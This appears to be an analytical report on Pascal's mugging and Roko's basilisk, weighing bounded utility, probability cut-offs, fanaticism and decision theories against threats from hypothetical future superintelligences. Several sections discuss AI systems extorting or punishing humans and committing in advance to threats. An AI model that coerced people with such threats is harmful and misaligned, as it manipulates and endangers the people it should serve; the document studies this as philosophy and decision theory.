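The commenters on Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether refusing the mugger is exactly as likely to save people as to kill them. One thought it was. Another answered that the mugger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third replied that a being from outside our world isn't an ordinary person, so facts about people might not apply to him. Even so, the mugger has named one threat and not its opposite, and the two could be equally likely only if his words were no evidence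 at all, which seems too much to claim.

Nobody has received a message from A or B, so there is no testimony to weigh. But the other arguments about which is more likely might not balance exactly.

### Lower credences for larger claims

If larger claims are less credible, the bidding war may stop. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. He proposed that situations in which many people are hurt should have little correlation with what a random person claims they can cause. In a world of N people whose fate depends on one of them, a person who doesn't know which one they are has only a 1/N chance of being the one who decides. Credence in such a claim therefore falls at least as fast as the number of victims grows.

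Suppose the credence in A, p, is 2,000,000 divided by A's punishment, H₁, and the credence in B, q, is 3,000,000 divided by B's punishment, H₂. When both punishments are a trillion, these credences are the two and three in a million of the first table. If A's punishment rises to 10 trillion, p drops to two in ten million, and pH₁ is still 2,000,000. Since qH₂ is still 3,000,000, the person should not help. Larger threats from either machine don't change this, because the penalty reduces the credence in proportion to the threat, so the original credences still decide the matter.

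Yudkowsky later objected that this penalty would force people to reject such claims despite overwhelming evidence. Suppose the mugger shows his powers by stopping the sun in the sky for an hour. If there is a one in 10³⁰ chance that a person would hallucinate this, the experience can raise the odds that the mugger is honest by a factor of at most 10³⁰. That is far too small an increase if the odds started at one in 3↑↑↑↑3.

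In his original post he considered a different penalty, which reduces the probability of hypotheses that need a lot of computation. This penalty blocks the mugging, but it also favours the idea that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a small universe takes less computation than a large one.

Hanson's reason also fits A and B badly. The mugger's victim is supposedly in the extraordinary position of deciding whether countless strangers live. A threatens each person with their own punishment, and everyone who hears of A is in the same position, so nobody's position has to be extraordinary. Someone could still argue that a very long punishment is less likely than a short one because keeping a victim alive takes resources. That is a reason to doubt some large threats, but it doesn't show that credence falls as fast as the punishment grows.

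### A limit on utility

Bounded utility limits how much an outcome can matter without changing the credences. Suppose no loss can be worse than 1,000,000, and c, the ordinary loss from helping, is 100. If p is three in a million and q is two in a million, the worst possible punishment from A adds an expected loss of only 3, and the worst from B adds 2. Helping is then worth about −102 and not helping −3. Both threats are smaller than c, so A's threat wouldn't justify helping even if B were impossible.

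The verdict depends on how large the limit is. In the table, the credences and cost are unchanged, and both machines threaten the maximum loss.

| Maximum loss | Advantage in credence that A needs | Better act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1 in 10,000 | Do not help |
| 100 million | about 1 in a million | Almost a tie |
| 1 trillion | about 1 in 10 billion | Help |

Once both threats reach the limit, their stakes are equal and raising either one further has no effect. The more credible threat can still succeed. If the limit is a million, a person whose credences are 0.001 in A and 0.0005 in B should help A, because the difference in expected value is about 500.

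Hájek and Jackson mention Russell Hardin and James Joyce as philosophers who insist that utility is bounded, though others defend unbounded utility. Utility might be bounded because people may be able to enjoy or suffer only so much. Hájek discusses this limit as a "saturation point", comparing it to a level of wealth beyond which more money makes no difference. He objects that God could have created people with a higher saturation point, and others with a still higher one. A similar objection applies to A and B, because a superintelligence able to punish people for millions of years might also be able to increase their capacity for suffering. A firm limit would then have to come from a person's preferences, not from the present human nervous system.

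A limit on utility is harder to accept when the stakes include other people. *Evaluating the Infinite* notes that with bounded utility, an additional happy life can't keep the same positive value no matter how many others there will be. Likewise, if each victim counts for 1 and the maximum loss is a million, a machine that torments two million people is no worse than one that torments a million. If utility approaches the limit gradually, each additional victim still counts, but later victims must count for less and less.

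Bounded utility also leads to extreme caution near the limit. Suppose no outcome can be worth more than 1,000,000, and someone is certain to get an outcome worth 999,000. A gamble with a 0.998 chance of the best possible outcome, and otherwise nothing, is worth at most 998,000. They would have to refuse it even if winning would save a trillion times as many lives as the certain outcome.

### Ignoring small probabilities

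The simplest way to dismiss the mugger is to treat the tiny probability that he is telling the truth as zero. Hájek and Jackson describe Nicholas Smith's principle of "rationally negligible probabilities," which holds that for every lottery in a decision, there is some probability below which a rational person may ignore outcomes. They also list Bradley Monton, who defended the wager against the mixed-strategies objection, among the philosophers who think people may ignore far-fetched possibilities.

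With a cut-off at one in 100,000, credences of two and three in a million both become zero. Helping is then worth −100 and not helping 0, whatever A and B threaten. A strict version of this rule gives odd results near the cut-off. Suppose p is just above it at 0.00001001, q is just below it at 0.00000999, and both machines threaten a trillion. A's threat counts as an expected loss of 10,010,000 and B's counts as zero. Without the cut-off, the two expected losses would differ by only 20,000.

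Hájek and Jackson repeat Kaczmarek's example of a small probability that does seem worth acting on. A warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives, and in exchange for a wallet she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles next week. Handing over the wallet seems reasonable, or at least more reasonable than in the mugger's case, even though the chance of snow is also tiny. They doubt that lowering the cut-off would sort such cases correctly. Someone might reply that magic powers are outlandish in a way that snow, though unlikely, is not. That reply requires an account of outlandishness, and Hájek and Jackson report that most attempts to refine the principle lead to new paradoxes.

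Having many possible agents causes a further difficulty, because each may fall below the cut-off while the group does not. Suppose there are twenty possible versions of A, at most one of which will exist. Their designs differ, but each would punish people who don't help, and each has a credence of three in a million. Considered separately, they are all ignored. But the credence that one of them will exist is sixty in a million, or six in 100,000, which is above the cut-off. With a punishment of a trillion, the expected loss from not helping is 60 million. A person could therefore justify either act by choosing how finely to divide the same possibilities.

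The obvious repair is to apply the cut-off to what happens to the person rather than to each machine. The person would add up the chances of a punishment at or above a certain severity across all machines, and ignore the total only if it is below the cut-off. The result would no longer depend on how finely someone describes A, but this method can still discard a group that matters to the comparison. If three versions of B each have a credence of three in a million, their total is nine in a million, just under the cut-off. The person would then ignore B but count all twenty versions of A, even though the B group is more than a seventh as likely as the A group. If B's punishment were a hundred times as bad as A's, ignoring B would reverse the choice.

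Risks spread over time can add up in the same way. Someone who takes a nine-in-a-million risk of death 100,000 times has about a 59 per cent chance of dying, even though each risk is below the cut-off. A person can avoid this by judging a series of risks together, but then has to decide where the series begins and ends. Kosonen argues that people who discount small probabilities are vulnerable to money pumps, which are series of bets that guarantee a loss.

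### The debate over fanaticism

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the general view behind the mugging. Hájek and Jackson define it as the view that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, that probability of getting some larger finite good is better than getting the first good for certain. In their example, one donation is certain to save 1,000 people from malaria. Another funds speculative research that has a one in 10,000 chance of saving far more people. If the research could save a billion people, it would save 100,000 lives in expectation. Many people would still choose to save the 1,000 for certain, but fanaticism implies that this choice is wrong if the number the research could save is large enough.

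Beckstead and Thomas argue that rejecting fanaticism has serious drawbacks. As Hájek and Jackson summarise the argument, a person must accept fanaticism, be implausibly averse to risk, or have intransitive preferences. Preferences are intransitive if someone prefers A to B and B to C, but doesn't prefer A to C.

A series of trades shows how the three options arise. Suppose someone is certain to save one life. Each trade reduces their chance of success by one per cent of its current value and multiplies the number of lives they would save by a million. Any single trade looks like an improvement, but after 2,000 trades the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. A person who accepts every trade and has transitive preferences must prefer that gamble to saving one life for certain, and more trades make the chance smaller still. To avoid this, they must either refuse some trade, even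 though it offers a million times as many lives for a slightly lower probability, or deny that a series of improvements must be an improvement overall.

The limits on the mugger's claim face this dilemma. If utility is bounded, a person eventually refuses a trade because extra lives add almost no value. If they ignore probabilities below a cut-off, they refuse a trade that would take the chance just below it, however many lives are on offer. Tarsney's theory, which only requires people to avoid stochastically dominated acts, partly avoids the dilemma because it often permits both the safe option and the gamble.

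Wilkinson (2022) accepts fanaticism, arguing that its strange consequences are easier to accept than those of rejecting it. Russell draws on his argument and on Beckstead and Thomas's, but concludes that the situation is unstable, since some plausible principles support fanaticism and others count against it. Hájek and Jackson leave the question open.

*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) applies the worry to actual research by considering hypotheses with a small probability p and an enormous impact I, such as possible dangers from physics experiments. Before acting on a large value of p multiplied by I, it recommends finding a lower bound for p and an upper bound for I, and conducting a "horizon scan" for other hypotheses with a similar or larger product. It also argues that credences a thousand times smaller than its own would still justify supporting some research,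 unless Pascal's mugging turns out to require greatly reducing the estimated impact.

A scan of that kind may be manageable for physics, but it has no obvious end for imaginary machines. Suppose a person considers a series of them, giving the first a probability of half of one in a million, the second a quarter of one in a million, the third an eighth, and so on, so that their combined probability is no more than one in a million. The first machine threatens 4 trillion, and each one after that threatens four times as much as the last. Odd-numbered machines punish people who don't help A, and even-numbered ones punish people who do.

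| Machines considered | Contribution of the latest machine | Total advantage of helping, before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 million | +2 million |
| 2 | −4 million | −2 million |
| 3 | +8 million | +6 million |
| 4 | −16 million | −10 million |
| 5 | +32 million | +22 million |

The recommended act changes with each added machine, and the total never settles. Fanaticism can't resolve this, since it is only the view that some stake is large enough to outweigh a small probability, and here there is always a larger stake on the other side. A penalty works only if it makes credences fall faster than the stakes rise. If they fell exactly as fast, each contribution would be the same size, and the total would alternate between, say, 2 million and zero. Bounded utility gives the series a definite total, because the credences shrink and the stakes stop growing. So does a cut-off applied to each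 machine, since at most 100,000 mutually exclusive possibilities can each have a credence of one in 100,000 or more.

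## What changes if the agents choose their threats in response to how people decide?

So far every machine has followed a fixed rule. Machine A, for example, punishes people who don't help build it, even those whom no threat would have persuaded. A strategic agent would threaten someone only if it expected to gain from doing so, so a person known to refuse might never receive a threat. The decision table then needs rethinking, because it treats the agents' actions as outside the person's control.

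This is harder because people decide whether to help A before it exists, and A decides whether to punish them afterwards, so each has to act on a guess about the other. Decision theorists usually approach such cases through Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the puzzle known as Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already predicted the choice and left. She put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the person to take that box alone.

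Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news would be that one had performed them. Most people who take only the opaque box find it full, and most who take both find it empty:

- taking only the opaque box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- taking both: (0.99 × 1,000) + (0.01 × 1,001,000) = 11,000

An evidential reasoner therefore takes one box. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they bring about, and nothing the person does now can change what is in the box. If they think the box is full with probability x, taking one box is worth $1,000,000x and taking both is worth $1,000,000x + $1,000. So a causal reasoner takes both, and usually leaves with $1,000. Defenders of the causal theory answer that the predictor rewards irrational people.

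Roko used a different theory, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares defend its successor, functional decision theory, under which a person should ask which output of their own decision procedure would lead to the best result. The predictor made her prediction by working through a model of that same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the person and the model to calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. So if the person decides to take one box, the model almost certainly did too. Taking one box is again worth 990,000 and taking two is worth 11,000, and no signal has to travel back in time.

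The causal theorist can object that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison changes the decision while holding the prediction of it fixed, which is like imagining a working calculator giving a different answer while arithmetic stays the same. They think no notion of what to hold fixed can settle the dispute, because each theory has its own. They prefer to judge theories by how much utility people who follow them obtain. Causal theorists don't accept that test either, so the two sides remain roughly even.

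A causal reasoner would sign a binding promise to take one box if someone offered it before the prediction, because the promise would cause the predictor to fill the box. So even on the causal theory, people can benefit from committing in advance to a response.

### Blackmail and policies

The evidential and functional theories disagree about some kinds of blackmail. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether there are termites writes to her only if either there are none and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. Suppose he predicts perfectly and the chance of termites is one in ten.

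| | No termites (0.9) | Termites (0.1) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner who would pay | Letter arrives, loses 1,000 | No letter, loses 1,000,000 | 100,900 |
| Homeowner who would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Letter arrives, loses 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

Once the letter arrives, an evidential reasoner pays, because paying would be evidence that her house has no termites. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites, and anyone who knows how she reasons can keep extracting money from her. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gave an earlier version in which the demand is $100 million and the feared loss is a scandal costing $150 million. Causal and functional reasoners both refuse to pay in such cases.

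Causal, evidential and functional reasoners stop agreeing when a person's response affects whether a threat arrives. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second only if she expects the person to take just that box after seeing it full. Causal and evidential reasoners would take both boxes if they saw the second one full, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The predictor foresees this and leaves the second box empty. A functional reasoner would take only the second box, so the predictor normally fills it.

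The cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory gives the same advice by evaluating policies instead of single acts. A policy specifies a response to each thing a person might observe. Someone with a policy of refusing blackmail will sometimes refuse when giving in would leave them better off, but a blackmailer who knows about the policy may decide not to make the threat.

### Would the machine have a reason to punish anyone?

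Roko's argument puts the future machine in the position of the person choosing boxes, and present-day people in the position of the predictor. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A wants people to help bring it into existence.
2. People who predict that A would punish refusal will help.
3. People make this prediction by following A's own reasoning, so their prediction matches A's eventual decision.
4. A therefore does better by being a machine that punishes refusal, and people who see this should help.

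For A, punishing is like leaving the $1,000 behind. A gives something up by punishing, and by the time it can do so, everyone has either helped or not. A machine that reasons causally would therefore not punish anyone. If Bob reasoned this way in the story of Alice and Bob on the wiki page about Roko's basilisk, Alice would see from his code that he will have no reason to punish her, so she can keep her money.

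Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the argument when he replied to it in 2014, but he couldn't rely on it because he rejects the causal theory. On his own theory, two agents who reason alike can act as if their decisions were linked. In the standard example, identical twins in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that twin gets nothing and the other gets $1,001,000. Twins who know that they reason identically should cooperate, because they will both reach the same conclusion. If Alice and Bob both reasoned this way and knew each other's code, Bob's threat might influence Alice's decision in a similar way.

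Yudkowsky's main reply is about knowledge. What A would like best is for people to believe the threat and help, and then to save itself the expense of carrying it out. So the threat gives A a reason to punish only if people can tell a machine that would really punish them from one that merely wants them to think so. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to do this even if they were trying to get themselves blackmailed. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a guide by a LessWrong moderator, likewise says that vaguely imagining a future AI doesn't amount to making a specific deal with it. ("Acausal" describes dealings between agents who can't physically affect each other and can only reason about each other.)

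A rough calculation, again invented for this purpose, shows how much this reply has to establish. Let v be the value to A of one person's help, k the cost to A of punishing one person, and r the chance that someone refuses even though A would really punish them. Let s be how much likelier people are to help a machine that would really punish than one that would bluff. Compared with bluffing, real punishment then gains A

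sv − rk

for each person who has heard of it. If people can't tell the two machines apart, s is zero and punishing is a pure loss. But if help is worth a thousand times the cost of punishment and nine people in ten refuse, A gains as soon as s exceeds 0.0009. For a machine that can punish cheaply, the link between people's guesses and its real policy could be very weak. Yudkowsky therefore needs s to be practically zero.

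Some forum users argue that s needn't be close to zero, because a person doesn't have to model the whole of a superintelligence, only the short piece of reasoning that bears on punishment, and humans can follow that. But a bluffing machine could go through the same reasoning and then do something else. People who have read about the basilisk would have the same thoughts about A whether or not it was bluffing, which is a good reason to think that s is extremely close to zero.

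This makes A's threat less credible, but it doesn't favour B. B's punishment would also come too late to change anything, so B has just as little reason to carry it out. The argument also leaves out machines that would punish for some other reason, such as a built-in rule or a liking for revenge, whether or not anyone had predicted them.

### Refusing as a policy

In a 2010 comment on the original post, Yudkowsky proposed taking part in exchanges that benefit both sides and ignoring all blackmail. The wiki page similarly suggests that the best general response is to commit credibly to never giving in. Nobody has proved that this works. According to the page, no one has formally defined a situation free of blackmail or shown that timeless or updateless reasoners would give in to blackmail.

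How well a policy of refusing works depends on how accurately the blackmailer judges people. Suppose a blackmailer threatens only those he expects to pay, is wrong about one person in a hundred, and always carries out his threat if the person refuses. He demands $1,000 and threatens $50,000 of damage. Someone who would pay has a 99 per cent chance of being threatened, so the expected loss is $990. Someone who would refuse has a one per cent chance of suffering the damage, so the expected loss is $500. Refusing is therefore better in this case.

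If the damage were $1,000,000, refusing would cost $10,000 on average and paying would be better. In general, refusing is better only when the blackmailer's error rate is below roughly the demand divided by the damage. If A's punishment is a loss of a trillion and helping A is a loss of 100, the error rate must be below about one in ten billion. A superintelligence might judge people that accurately, but it might have little information about someone who died long before.

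### Other agents notice who gives in

The case for refusing is stronger when several agents could make threats. Anglo-Saxon kings paid Viking raiders to leave, and the payments, later called Danegeld, encouraged the raiders to return. Forum users argue that, in the same way, someone who gives in to the superintelligence most eager to extort them shows every other agent, including those with the opposite demand, that threats work on them.

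We can weigh this with a small model made for this report, not taken from the literature. In it, some agents of each type punish regardless of a person's policy, while others threaten only people who give in to threats. H is a trillion and c is 100.

| Type of agent | Credence | Someone who refuses all threats | Someone who gives in to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-type that punishes everyone who doesn't help | 1 in a million | Punished | Spared |
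| A-type that threatens only people who give in | Any | Spared | Spared, because they help |
| B-type that punishes everyone who helps A | 1 in a million | Spared | Punished |
| B-type that threatens only people who give in | 1 in a million | Spared | Punished |

Refusing carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing a trillion, which is an expected loss of 1,000,000. Giving in to A carries twice that chance and also costs 100, so its expected loss is 2,000,100. The A-types that threaten only people who give in make no difference, however likely they are, because they never punish either person. (This assumes that they never misjudge anyone.)

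Giving in becomes better when the credence in the A-types that ignore policies exceeds the combined credence in the two B-types by more than c/H, which is one in ten billion.

| Credence in A-types that punish regardless of policy | Refuse | Give in to A | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | −1,000,000 | −2,000,100 | Refuse |
| 2 in a million | −2,000,000 | −2,000,100 | Refuse, by 100 |
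| 3 in a million | −3,000,000 | −2,000,100 | Give in |

The policy removes from A's side of the comparison only the agents that respond to policies, so people who adopt it still have to judge which agent is more likely.

The B-type that threatens only people who give in is also doubtful. If it could foresee that a person would obey A regardless of B's threat, the threat would gain it nothing, and a strategic agent wouldn't make it. Without this type, giving in leads to a loss of 1,000,100, and refusing is better only by the 100 lost by helping. This B-type belongs in the model only if it commits to its threat before it knows which agent the person will obey, or if it wants to discourage people from giving in to anyone.

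Even an agent that hates extortion might not punish people who give in to it. Yudkowsky suggested that a friendly superintelligence could cancel the effects of whatever blackmailed people had done, which would remove the blackmailer's motive without hurting anybody. Elsewhere he proposed that agents should destroy those who threaten others with the opposite of what those others value, but not torture them in return. If most opponents of extortion behaved like this, people who gave in would have less to fear from B, though A would also have less to gain from threatening them.

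The model also favours refusing to help A by making that exactly what B wants. Suppose instead that the B-types want help for themselves, and that the B-type that ignores policies punishes everyone who doesn't help it. The loss from refusing A is then 2,000,000, and the loss from giving in to A is still 2,000,100. The advantage of refusing falls to 100, and a slight increase in the credence in A-types that ignore policies would reverse it.

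### A society of agents

Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about when such agents can cooperate, thinks it is a mistake to focus on a single threatening machine. In *Acausal normalcy* he imagines many civilisations that can't communicate but can reason about one another. In the usual story, one civilisation simulates another, which simulates the first in turn, and so on. Critch argues that they could reach agreements with far less effort by writing out arguments or proofs about each other. Working out what most of them would approve of would also be more efficient than striking a separate deal with each.

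The result would be something like shared norms, and Critch expects respect for boundaries to be among them. He uses "boundary" to mean anything that separates one being or group from another, such as skin, a fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means asking for consent before crossing it. Torturing people to make them build you would clearly violate this norm. If enough powerful agents upheld it, A might lose more in its dealings with them by using extortion than it could gain from a few frightened humans.

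Critch notes that norms aren't laws of physics, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey them. Some commenters on his post are more doubtful. Wei Dai asked why civilisations would settle on norms instead of merging their goals into a single utility function. He also pointed out that if most civilisations lose control of the AI they build, most members of this society might be machines that nobody intended.

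The moderator's guide describes Critch's picture as helpful for anxious readers, and compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and others not. The adults have rules among themselves, but the guide says humans probably can't take part yet. Some forum users worry that superintelligences might therefore agree not to extort one another without extending the agreement to humans. They compare this to how people condemn cruelty to one another but still kill animals in large numbers, partly because animals can't bargain.

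### Racing to commit first

Critch's norms need time and reflection, but strategic agents may have reasons to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how they came to face the choice. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone likely to yield and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they yield to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

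Among such agents, the first to commit has an advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both do this at once, they crash. Kokotajlo counts an agent as committing "first" if it commits before it has learned, or worked out, what the other has committed to, even if the other committed earlier.

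A could therefore be built a century from now and still commit itself first, by deciding to punish refusal before considering how people respond to threats. In the small model, it would then be an A-type that ignores policies, and refusing gives no protection against that type. A person who resolves never to give in has also made a binding commitment, and can't be sure that A hasn't done the same. B could commit early too, so the race to commit first doesn't by itself make A's threat more likely than B's.

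Agents with good intentions can still end up at war. Kokotajlo imagines two machines that each decide, after thinking for a short while, to punish bullies heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than it would get under the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing the gains from a deal. The other uses a different formula, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments lock them into war. More thought beforehand would have helped both, but each had a reason to commit before thinking it through.

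One objection is that brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that a machine could make itself keep a terrible commitment by changing its code, that others might find such a commitment easier to believe, and that some machines would be hard to retaliate against. He says he isn't certain that the problem is big.

Yudkowsky thinks that only agents who "act like idiots" get into these races. In his example, two sides are dividing $10. He considers $5 each fair, but the other side insists on $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if he refuses. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other side would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so it would gain nothing by demanding more, however early it committed itself.

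This rule also limits the damage from honest disagreement. If each side sincerely thinks $5.50 is its own fair share, each would accept the other's demand for $5.50 with a probability just under 4.50/5.50, or about 82 per cent. The deal would fall through about 18 per cent of the time instead of always. Against A, the rule amounts to plain refusal, because a person owes A nothing and any chance of giving in would make the threat worth something to A. As in the small model, this removes a strategic A's reason to threaten but doesn't help against an A that has already bound itself.

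The dispute is still open. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first argued that an agent could resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Days later its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the solution might stop a small clash between commitments from escalating into disaster. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) set out a research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements", changes to the way agents bargain that would leave all of them better off. CLR acknowledges that researchers may learn little about future AI systems from tests on current ones.

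### Is it too late to refuse?

Some people on the forums accept that refusal is a good policy but doubt that they can still adopt it, because they have already thought about the basilisk at length and a commitment made afterwards may not count. On the causal theory, this worry has little force, since A doesn't exist yet and anyone alive can still decide how they will respond before A could learn of it. On the timeless and updateless theories, what matters is the conclusion a person's reasoning finally reaches, and someone who is still deliberating hasn't reached it. The worry is more serious if it is about willpower, because someone who resolves to refuse but would give in after a bad enough night doesn't really have a policy of refusing.

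Others suspect that the rival machines would cooperate. All of them might prefer people who help build superintelligences, and they could agree to punish only those who refuse. If the three agents in the small model that punish anyone did this, and counted helping A as enough, refusing would bring a loss of 3,000,000, compared with only 100 for giving in. But machines that compete to be built have conflicting interests, and one that loses out when A is built has little reason to reward the people who helped build A.

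According to the moderator's guide, someone new writes to LessWrong about once a month in distress over these questions, and explanations rarely relieve the distress, because there is always another case to worry about. Much of the guide's advice is about sleep, exercise, friends and therapy. It also argues that if acausal extortion is a danger, thinking about it makes things worse, and if it isn't, worrying is a waste of time. This argument is a little too quick, because careful thought might also reduce the danger. But nobody has identified an act that reliably protects people from both A and B.

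One commenter on the guide agrees that extortion between future machines and present-day humans probably doesn't work, but worries about the time after advanced AI exists. Yudkowsky's reply depends on people being unable to tell what a distant superintelligence would really do, but a superintelligence on Earth might be able to tell.
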